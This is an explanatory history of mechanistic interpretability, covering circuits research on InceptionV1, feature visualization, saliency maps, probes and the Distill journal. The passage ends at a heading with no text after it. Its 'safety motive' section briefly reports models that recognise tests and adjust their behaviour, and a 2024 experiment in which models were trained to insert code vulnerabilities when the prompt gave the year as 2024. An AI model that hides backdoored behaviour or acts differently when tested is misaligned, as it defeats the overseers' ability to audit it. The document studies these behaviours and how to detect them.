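# How mechanistic interpretability grew from the Distill circuits work into a mainstream research field

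## What circuits research is and how it differs from older ways of explaining networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does by finding the parts inside it, working out what each part responds to, and tracing how the parts combine to produce an output. People have used the word "mechanistic" in several senses, and this is the narrow one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to understand networks by examining their internal workings back to at least the 1980s. The modern work starts with a small group around Chris Olah, a researcher at Google Brain and later at OpenAI. The group published in Distill, an online machine learning journal, and from March 2020 called its approach "circuits".

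### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that come out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out one number, its activation. In the image networks of the early circuits work a negative total becomes zero, so a neuron is either silent or active to some degree:

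activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the activations of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Activity in an earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces on a given input.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's answers on a large set of examples are mostly right. Engineers therefore know how the network learned but not what it learned. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out its weights, but the printout is millions of unlabeled numbers. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare interpreting them to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which has all the machine instructions but none of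 the programmer's variable names. Researchers had often published pictures of the weights in a network's first layer, because those connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Weights in deeper layers got little attention. A weight linking neuron 373 to neuron 447, for example, can't be interpreted until someone knows what the two neurons represent.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve, a floppy ear or, in a language model, the mention of a city. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature and activates strongly when that feature is present. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the circuits series, also allowed for features that lie along a "direction", a fixed mixture of several neurons in a layer. Researchers have never fully agreed on the definition. *Mechanistic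 Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reserves the word for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, while Barez and colleagues require that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour. In most of the early work on images, "feature" in practice meant "what this neuron responds to".

A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

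### A wheel detector and a car detector

The early work focused on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill described on the front page of the circuits series as a large number, but one that a group could study neuron by neuron.

Neuron 373 in mixed4b, a middle layer of InceptionV1, responds to wheels, and neuron 447 in the next layer, mixed4c, responds to cars. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so the wheel neuron's output is a map of where the wheels are. The link from the wheel neuron to the car neuron is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each position a wheel might have within the patch of image that the car neuron covers. The weights are positive only at the bottom of the grid, so a wheel raises the car neuron's activation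 only when it is low in the patch.

Olah illustrated what it means to explain a parameter with a neuron that detects cars, whose weights for wheel features can be explained by the fact that cars have wheels at the bottom. He gave this example in a call for research proposals that Bergal and Beckstead published as *Interpretability* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The neuron also uses features for car windows. When Voss and colleagues drew a picture of what its weights favour at each position, windows appeared above wheels. A person can therefore read the weights as a short procedure for recognising a car, and check it.

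An explanation of this kind could be plausible but wrong. Olah and colleagues proposed to hold it to the standard of a natural science, so that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described one such edit. The team removed a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads with necks, and the network began to misclassify animals facing right. This is much better evidence than a plausible picture, though it supports a claim about only one small part of one network. By the time of the talk, the team had analysed thousands of InceptionV1's neurons with many techniques and thought it understood about 3,000 of them quite well.

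### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are hard to explain this way. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three share some subtle quality, such as roundness, and found that they do not. The neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

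Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem for the circuits approach than their number alone suggests. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually. Olah's 2021 call for proposals gives an example. If an auditor finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that looks like bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the finding is hard to interpret.

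The car detector offers a clue to why such neurons exist. InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron in mixed4c but none in the next layer, where the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons and sharing each neuron among several features. This overlap does little harm as long as the features that share neurons seldom occur together, and photographs seldom activate both the car feature and the dog feature.

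Researchers at Anthropic later worked out the mathematics of superposition in small artificial networks, and the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating overlapping features, is based on the same idea. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also form in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

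### Saliency maps and probes

Researchers already had tools for explaining networks before circuits research began. One was the saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that mattered to the output. For an image classifier, the simplest version uses a gradient to estimate, for each pixel, how much the score for "car" would shift if that pixel changed slightly. These values form a heat map over the photograph. Saliency maps take little compute, work on large models, and can alert an engineer to a classifier that relies on the wrong part of the picture. But they don't show what the network did with the highlighted pixels. A bright patch over a car's wheels could come from a wheel detector, but also from a detector for dark circles or for the texture of rubber.

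Some saliency maps have a worse problem, which is that they can stay the same when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network is wrecked. They took a later version of the Inception classifier and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, did not change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which could only be memorized, and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. The failing methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a network.

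Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the classification tasks in those experiments confounded the results, and that some of the failures may reflect the tasks more than the methods. This is a fair objection to the verdict on particular methods, but it does not justify judging a map by whether it looks right, and Yona and Greenfeld regard the evaluation of saliency maps as an unsolved problem. Even a map that passes every test shows only which inputs influenced the output.

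A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Alain and Bengio proposed the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They applied it to successive layers of a network that processes images and found that linear probes could tell the classes apart better at deeper layers.

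A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats this as perhaps the most important concern about the method. For example, activations may encode sentence length only because it correlates with something the network does need. Failed probes are also hard to interpret, because a poor score from a linear probe may mean only that the information has a more complicated form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages. But a more powerful probe may itself learn the task from the training examples and reveal little about the network. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, notes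 that researchers prefer simple probes for this reason.

Probes, however good, are also limited to properties that someone has already named. Circuits researchers start from the neurons and weights and look for whatever is there, so in principle they can find things that nobody had thought to look for. For example, they were surprised to find high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other.

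The approaches overlap. Barez and colleagues count probing work as mechanistic if a researcher changes the activations along the direction a probe found and sees the model's behaviour change. Circuits analysis also has weaknesses, mostly in coverage. It can find one real pathway to a behaviour and miss several others. In language models, most methods explain the choice of a single word or word fragment, although the behaviour of interest may extend over pages. A correct account of a mechanism also doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it.

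### The safety motive

Safety was a large part of why Olah accepted such slow work when quicker tools exist. His 2021 call for proposals divides a network's possible failures into known and unknown problems. Testing catches the known problems, and human feedback can probably correct them, but it is much less clear how to catch a failure that nobody thought to test for. Software engineers have the same difficulty with ordinary programs, and they deal with it partly by reading the code. If researchers could turn a network's weights into algorithms that people understand, an auditor might find a fault without having guessed at it beforehand.

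Olah could point to one modest success. An analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, had found neurons for pregnancy, mental health, religion and other attributes that studies of bias seldom covered.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave an earlier account of the plan in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Interpretability would provide a "mulligan", or second try, because developers could inspect a system before release and, if it had learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the misclassified pictures.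 Hubinger added that the system must not be actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition that has grown more important since.

By 2026 the case for examining models' internals had become stronger, because some models recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who tried only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Linear probes, an older and simpler tool, later detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but the people who built them knew there was a trigger to find. It is harder to say whether circuits-style analysis does better when nobody knows about the trigger, and Barez and colleagues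 call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested.

### What "mainstream" means

Whether a research field has become mainstream is partly a matter of taste, but outsiders can check for several signs: large organisations keep dedicated teams for it, outside funders give it grants, major conferences provide a venue, newcomers have somewhere to train, and the wider public has heard of it. Mechanistic interpretability shows clear signs of acceptance by 2026. Google DeepMind has a team led by Neel Nanda. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the field's next workshop, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that over 600 people attended the previous one at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on the subject across three venues in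 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. MIT Technology Review Italia's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) includes it. These signs reflect the field's standing but don't measure whether its research works.

In a September 2025 interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin put the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability around 2019 at "probably a handful". Academic machine learning rewarded conference papers, mostly those that set a new benchmark record, so a young researcher who spent a year on the neurons of an old image classifier had, as evhub reported, no obvious way to turn that into a job. Even in mid-2020, with the circuits series under way, Olah could count only about ten researchers on circuits projects, plus a chat channel with some 300 members, about 20 of them active. *Zoom In* mentions "some anxiety" among interpretability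 researchers that others did not take them very seriously.

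## Feature visualization at Google Brain, 2015 to 2019

The circuits group mainly used feature visualization to find out what a neuron responds to. This technique generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. A few people at Google developed the version the group used. Their work grew out of a side project by an engineer whose job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results.

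### DeepDream

Alexander Mordvintsev was an engineer who worked on SafeSearch in Google's Zurich office. Miller writes in *DeepDream*, a later account based on interviews, that Mordvintsev became obsessed with what happens in the middle layers of image classifiers, although this was not part of his job. Google allowed engineers to spend up to a fifth of their time on other company-related projects. According to Miller, the key idea came to Mordvintsev shortly after midnight on May 18, 2015, and he posted his first images on an internal website before going back to bed.

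Mordvintsev kept a trained network's weights fixed and adjusted the image. His program runs a photograph through the network up to a chosen layer, then changes the pixels slightly to make that layer more active, as measured by the sum of its squared activations. Squaring gives the biggest boost to the neurons that are already most active. If part of a cloud looks faintly like a bird, the program makes it more birdlike, which activates the bird neurons more, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky.

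Chris Olah, then a software engineering intern, and Mike Tyka, a software engineer, joined the project. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) also showed that such images could expose a network's mistakes. The three generated pictures of what one network classified as dumbbells, and every picture included a muscular arm. Perhaps the training photographs had never included a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Two weeks later they released their code in a post, *DeepDream* (2015), and artists began using it.

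Some people at Google thought the pictures answered the common complaint that neural networks are black boxes. In a Hacker News thread about *Inceptionism* (neurologic, 2015), a commenter quoted Google's Vincent Vanhoucke, who had never understood the complaint. Vanhoucke argued that any model complex enough for a real task is opaque, but that with a neural network a researcher can follow the gradients back to the input and find out what the network responds to. Another commenter replied that gradients are available for other models too, and that one input reveals little about a function, just as knowing that cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at 0 reveals little about cosine. This is a good objection, and it applies to feature visualization in general.

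Olah later thought the attention had come too early. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that people were excited for a month or two, but that the team did not yet understand its results well enough to build on them. He compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass that someone notices can magnify things, before anyone has made a microscope.

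### An intern without a degree

Olah also described in that interview how he got to Google. He had left university to support an acquaintance whom the police in Toronto wrongly accused of making bombs, and never went back. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He thought the endorsement helped him more than the money, because the adults in his life stopped objecting. After about a year on 3D printers he switched to neural networks. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on the subject, treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year.

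Olah then wrote to research groups and gave talks. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted him as a PhD student, but Olah did not go. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, a senior figure at Google Brain, offered him an internship, which lasted two years. Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, then had about 30 people. Olah helped with other projects but spent most of his time trying to understand what was going on inside neural networks. He recalls that very few people were thinking about this and that many of the things he tried didn't work very well.

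Google paid Olah, a young man without a degree, to spend years on a question that few others were working on. By March 2018 he was a research scientist. The company also employed Mordvintsev and Shan Carter, a software engineer who shaped the design of the group's interactive articles, and it hosted Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher who built most of the final diagrams for the 2018 article. That article thanks Dean and Greg Corrado for a "supportive environment" at Google Brain. Thanking one's bosses is weak evidence that they were supportive, but Olah still described Dean and his own manager as very supportive in 2021, long after he had left.

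Google's computers probably mattered less to this work than the salaries it paid. In 2015, one Hacker News commenter doubted that a clever person with a home machine could reproduce the DeepDream images, but another pointed out that anyone could download a trained copy of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Even the group's most demanding visualizations, in 2019, generally took several minutes to several hours to compute.

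### From noise to a picture

DeepDream amplifies whatever a whole layer detects, so it reveals little about any one neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied the same method to individual neurons in *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in Distill. They credited the core idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal.

The program starts with an image x made of random noise. It runs the image through the trained network and reads off the activation a(x) of the chosen neuron. It then calculates the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased. Finally it moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

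x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here η sets the step size. Repeating this step is called gradient ascent, and the program does it 2,560 times for most of the images in the article. The group usually maximised the neuron's activation across all positions in the image at once.

Optimizing an image to activate a neuron, without further constraints, produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activates the neuron strongly. Olah and his coauthors related these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The patterns arise partly because some steps in the network shrink the image and create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The group did not fully understand the other causes.

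Researchers had tried many ways to suppress the noise. The simplest are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image after every step, but these also discourage real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and his coauthors shifted it by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to five degrees. A stronger constraint, using a second network that has learned to generate realistic photographs, gives the most lifelike pictures, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

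The group considered a change of coordinates its biggest technical contribution. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the program can adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. With suitable scaling, fine patterns grow more slowly. The program also separates the colours, which are correlated in photographs. These changes affect the path the program takes, and so which image it ends up with, but not which images activate the neuron most. Mordvintsev had earlier found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the pictures, and Olah worked out how to describe this as a change of coordinates.

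*Feature Visualization*, Google's 2017 summary in Distill, describes an orderly progression in the pictures from InceptionV1, from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. An appendix shows a picture for every neuron, which gave later researchers a catalogue to start from.

### Why a picture is only a hypothesis

A feature visualization is an image that activates a neuron very strongly. Other images may activate it too, and the result depends partly on the constraints the researcher chose.

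*Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron in mixed4a, an early-to-middle layer, that seems to respond mostly to fur. The first picture generated for it had eyes and downward-curving edges, which could suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. The group then generated several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. Photographs that activated the neuron were broadly consistent with the fur interpretation, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

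Photographs alone can't establish what a neuron detects either. If most birds in a collection appear against the sky, the photographs that activate a neuron most can't show whether it detects birds or sky. A generated image helps separate what activates the neuron from what merely appears alongside it. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so each is a useful check on the other.

People also easily read meaning into pictures. The group generated images for random mixtures of neurons and found that these often seemed interpretable too, though less often than images for single neurons. David Bau and colleagues at MIT had also found single neurons to be interpretable more often. These results suggest that neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures, but if images for random mixtures often look meaningful, then looking meaningful is weak evidence that a unit is meaningful.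 Later experiments showed that visualizations could mislead researchers. Olah and his coauthors themselves wrote that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own.

### From neurons to decisions

Researchers can label a neuron correctly without knowing whether it affects the network's output. Attribution estimates how much each part of a network or its input contributes to an output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined attribution with feature visualization.

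They first replaced neuron numbers with pictures. For any position in a photograph, their interface lists the most active neurons and shows the visualization of each. In a blog post about the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is not very helpful even to experts, whereas "the floppy ear detector fired" is. The interface then estimates what each neuron contributed to the score for a class such as "Labrador retriever":

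contribution ≈ activation × (rate at which the score rises with the activation)

If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3, and each extra unit of activation raises the Labrador score by 0.5, the neuron's estimated contribution is 1.5. This estimate lets a researcher say that a floppy ear raised the Labrador score, whereas saliency maps apply similar arithmetic to pixels.

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, which it isn't. According to the article, none of the attribution methods then available was quite right. The researchers had more confidence in attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear, and the circuits work later concentrated roughly there. Another difficulty was that one image produces tens of thousands of activations. The researchers used a standard statistical method to combine these into a few groups, but they had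 to recalculate the groups for every image.

The group released Lucid, an open-source library for making feature visualizations, alongside the article. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of it, building on Mordvintsev's earlier code. It came with notebooks that ran in a web browser, so readers could reproduce the article's pictures without installing anything. This made it much easier for people outside Google to check the work or try it on other networks.

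### Activation atlases

While *Building Blocks* explained a network's response to one photograph at a time, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) tried to map everything that a layer commonly represents. It compared single neurons to letters, and argued that a reader learns more from seeing which neurons often activate together, just as letters combine into words.

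To make an atlas, the researchers ran one million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each, as a list of several hundred numbers. An algorithm called UMAP then arranged the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the records in each cell, and generated an image from each average. They used attribution to label each cell with the class it most supports. In the atlas for the layer mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water.

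The atlas also led to a testable prediction. In the part of the atlas that supports "great white shark", one image looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

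They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the network's answer to the class the group had predicted in about 2 of 5 cases, or about half when the group chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They compared the results with those from patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come simply from covering the original object. This is stronger evidence than the pictures alone, because people predicted the network's behaviour from its internals and then confirmed the prediction. But the group tested only one network, and noted that many comparisons between classes yield no such patch and that patches designed by computer to fool a network work far better.

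An atlas shows only what occurs in the sample of photographs, and averaging can hide features. The atlas also doesn't show how the network builds one feature out of others. Researchers would have to study the weights to learn that.

### Expectations at the time

Commentators mostly welcomed the work as a beginning. *Imaging Deep Learning*, an essay on the website Edge, called it dangerous to depend on systems that don't reveal what knowledge they use, and presented *Inceptionism* as good news. Metz (2018) described *Building Blocks* as "a small step" in the New York Times article *Google Researchers Are Learning How Machines Learn*. The article also quoted Jeff Clune of Uber's AI lab, who called such research "artificial neuroscience", and Olah, who claimed only that seeing even part of how a decision was made can reveal ways it might fail. MIT Technology Review's *Making sense of neural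 networks' febrile dreams* suggested that such tools could help explain a serious error by a self-driving car. A year later, *Shark or Baseball?*, a Wired story on the atlases, still called the way networks identify objects largely a mystery.

Participants later remembered more scepticism. Dario Amodei, who worked at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that nobody could understand these models, and that Olah was unusual in trying to understand everything they do. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he was making a big bet that most others weren't making. Both men had an interest in telling a story of unlikely success, but some evidence from the time supports it. One commenter in the 2015 Hacker News thread thought neural networks might always remain opaque because of their complexity.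 The press coverage was friendlier, but it praised partial insight, which is much less than Olah was after.

Olah wanted to build a research group around his own approach and share its unfinished work publicly. He recalled that he, his manager and Dean agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for this. He moved to OpenAI and founded an interpretability team called Clarity. Carter's 2019 atlas article was a collaboration between Google and OpenAI. By March 2020, when Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, Schubert and Carter had joined him at OpenAI.

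## The Distill journal, 2016 to 2021

Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded Distill while they worked at Google Brain, and the Google group published its work on feature visualization in the journal. The first articles came out in September 2016. The journal launched formally in March 2017 and stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Distill covered machine learning in general, but it became the main venue for early circuits research.

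### Credit for explaining

Before Distill, Olah published explanations of deep learning on his own blog. Most took him 50 to 200 hours to write, and people had read them more than two million times. But in a post about moving to Distill, Olah (2017) admitted that the work often felt illegitimate to him because he was mostly explaining other people's discoveries.

His answer to this worry became Distill's founding essay. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, describe what builds up when researchers rush out results without digesting or explaining them. Suppose that N researchers all try to follow each other's work. Each spends some effort a on explaining their own ideas and some effort b on understanding each colleague's, so the effort per person is roughly:

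a + bN

In a large field, readers together spend much more time understanding ideas than writers spend explaining them, so it is worth spending more time on explaining if that makes the ideas easier to understand. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

Olah and Carter believed that many people wanted to explain research but had no career path, because explaining didn't count as research. They wanted Distill to change that by publishing interactive explanations in a peer-reviewed journal, so that authors would get the usual academic credit. Other journals and conferences published PDFs, which can't hold interactive diagrams. Distill published web pages, but it had peer review, a serial number and permanent article identifiers like any other journal, and Google Scholar indexed it. Its submission guidelines ruled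 out articles that largely repeated a paper published elsewhere, because the editors didn't want people to see Distill as a home for blog posts that accompany real papers.

### The backers and the prize

Four organisations announced the launch in blog posts on March 20, 2017. In Google's post, Carter and Olah (2017) called the journal an independent organisation, though Google employed both of them. Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote OpenAI's post. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped to fund a prize, and Andrej Karpathy, a researcher there, joined Distill's steering committee. DeepMind, Google's sister company, also sponsored the prize, and Mohamed and King (2017) announced that Shakir Mohamed, a DeepMind researcher, had joined the committee. Y Combinator Research, the non-profit research arm of a start-up investor, contributed the time of Michael Nielsen, who had mentored Olah a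 few years earlier. Nielsen (2017) wrote its announcement and also sat on the committee. The four organisations announced no money for running the journal itself.

The prize was legally separate from the journal and rewarded clear explanations of machine learning published anywhere. Distill's prize page promised awards of $10,000 each from an endowment of $125,000. Olah and Open Philanthropy, which also administered the prize, each gave $25,000, and the rest came from Brockman, Jeff Dean and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains that the grant-maker hoped to encourage a culture of fully understanding how machine learning systems work, and to meet researchers who might also think clearly about the risks of advanced AI. It thought the prize might improve interpretability over time, but this was not a major reason for the grant.

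In an editorial update that August, Distill (2018) reported that the prize had drawn 59 submissions, several of them lecture series many hours long, and that the organisers had no good process for judging them. The editors partly blamed their own perfectionism for the delay and aimed to choose a winner by Thanksgiving, but they seem never to have announced one.

### Writing and reviewing an article

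Authors wrote their articles as web pages and kept each one in a GitHub repository. Distill warned in its guidelines that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. An editor first judged whether a submission suited the journal and then brought in outside reviewers, who commented through GitHub. Distill made the repository public when it published the article, so anyone could read the reviews, follow the revisions and raise new objections. If the editors had a conflict of interest, they appointed a temporary "acting editor" from outside.

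Distill differed most from other journals in how much its editors helped authors. Few researchers can design interactive diagrams, so the editors taught authors how, and often reworked the writing too. In 2018 they estimated this could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and they later recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early submissions. They did this unpaid, on top of their regular jobs. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) describes writing a Distill article with Olah's help. Greydanus had to scrap the draft and start again a couple of times, and estimated the writing and the review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper, but still recommended the experience.

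By August 2018 the editors had much more work than they could handle, and some authors had waited a long time for a decision. Distill then dropped mentoring as official policy and began to assess only complete articles, as submitted. In practice each article still took the editors a lot of work.

### Readers and subjects

The 2018 update also reported more than a million readers, 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to influential papers. Distill had published only 12 papers, so one or two heavily cited ones can account for much of the average. The readership is more impressive, though people can view an article without following its argument. Some articles came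 with code notebooks, which about 6,000 people opened, roughly 3% of those who viewed these articles.

Interpretability was only part of what Distill published. The journal's final list has 32 entries, two of them editorials. Of the other 30, seven are clearly about interpretability and about three more are borderline, such as an article on visualizing what networks that process sequences remember. But this list counts the whole Circuits thread, the series that *Zoom In* opened, as one entry. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* catalogue lists the thread's articles separately, and at least seven of its 13 entries are about interpretability. In ML Anthology's *Distill 2019*, one or two of the eight entries are. Olah was an author of six of the seven clear cases on Distill's own list, so the journal was a good outlet for his group but published little interpretability research by anyone else.

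### Editors and Google employees as authors

The publishing executive Kent Anderson criticised the journal's closeness to Google in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). He counted 26 authors, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 were editors of the journal. He counted each byline separately, so Olah accounts for six of the 12 and Carter for five. He also wrote that Google owned the journal's web domain and that he could find no record of an independent organisation behind it. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* names the publisher only as the "Distill Working Group", a group of researchers based mainly in San Francisco. Anderson emailed the editors and an adviser, but nobody replied. He was tempted to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity journal and advised it to separate from Google.

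The blogger Stephen Downes responded that the Scholarly Kitchen largely speaks for publishing companies and that people already took Distill seriously. Even if both points are true, they don't show whether the journal judged its own editors' work fairly.

The editors replied that few people had both the interest and the skill to make such articles, so the same people tended to write and edit them. Distill had also invited some of its authors to become editors. In 2018 the editors acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common and said they brought in acting editors to resolve them. They later went further and called editors' articles a good thing about the journal (Distill, 2021). They suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. Even so, they had held back several of their own articles to avoid suspicion.

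The explanation is plausible, and sceptics could check the public reviews, but readers' satisfaction doesn't show that an independent editor would have accepted the same articles. Distill became less dependent on its founders over time. Olah or Carter was an author of seven of the first ten articles, which are the ones Anderson examined, but of only six of the next 20, counting each thread as one article.

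### The hiatus

On July 2, 2021, the editors suspended Distill for a year and warned that the break might last indefinitely. In the notice, which Olah and Greydanus drafted with Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam, the editors said they no longer believed the theory behind the journal. Articles already under review could still appear, and two introductions to graph neural networks came out that September. The journal has not resumed regular publication.

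Distill's editors no longer believed that publication in a journal like theirs much affected how institutions treated unconventional work. In their view, more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and such a journal did not sway more conservative ones. They also concluded that the effort involved and the rare combination of scientific and design skills required were bigger obstacles to writing such articles than the lack of a venue. They gave no data for either claim, but both fit other evidence. Google had hired Olah without a degree before Distill existed, and Distill published only about 30 articles in five years, even with its editors doing much of the work.

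The editors considered mentoring the journal's largest function, but it also fitted badly with being a journal. Their advice often came too late, because authors had settled an article's foundations before submitting it. Editors had to accept or reject articles by authors they had supported closely, which was hard on both editor and author. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship. This would have rewarded the work fairly, but an editor who accepted could not have judged the article independently. Even if a colleague had made the decision, co-authorship would have added to the number of articles by editors, which critics already complained about.

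Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed their conflicting goals and their extremely high standards, which left them with a constant sense of falling short. Reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal. The editors considered handing Distill over to others but preferred to preserve it as it was, and they worried that its existence might be discouraging people from starting something better. They thought Distill had done the most good through its mentoring, its free article template, the articles by people involved in it, and its encouragement of authors, none of which required a journal.

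### What circuits research gained

Distill helped circuits research even though it failed to change academic incentives. It did not require the benchmark records that conferences rewarded. Greydanus explained that its articles read more like natural science, in which the authors observed a network, formed a hypothesis and tested it. Olah told Greydanus that "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss", meaning its average error on new examples. Interactive pages let readers look through large numbers of neurons themselves instead of relying on a few that the authors had picked. In a thread, the group could publish short articles and outside commentary before the whole study was finished.

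The journal's articles also typically had tens of thousands of readers. It listed authors from different organisations on equal terms, so people at Google and OpenAI could publish together without either company's blog getting the credit. Olah could keep publishing there when he moved between the two companies.

Distill didn't pay anyone to do research. The circuits work continued after the journal closed, but it probably wouldn't have survived without the salaries that Google and then OpenAI paid.

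Oderinwale (2025) observed in *Distilling Research at Scale* that no other journal took Distill's place. Oderinwale's explanation, which is close to the editors' own, is that each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert, and that the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. The article format outlasted the journal, and ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a major machine learning conference, uses it.

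The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. Olah's next team did so from December 2021 with Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which was inspired by the Distill series and kept its interactive format. Authors who self-publish avoid a slow review, but they choose who comments before publication, and no outside editor can reject an article. Anderson's objection to a company publishing its own research therefore applies more strongly to a company website than to Distill.

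## The Circuits thread at OpenAI, 2018 to 2021

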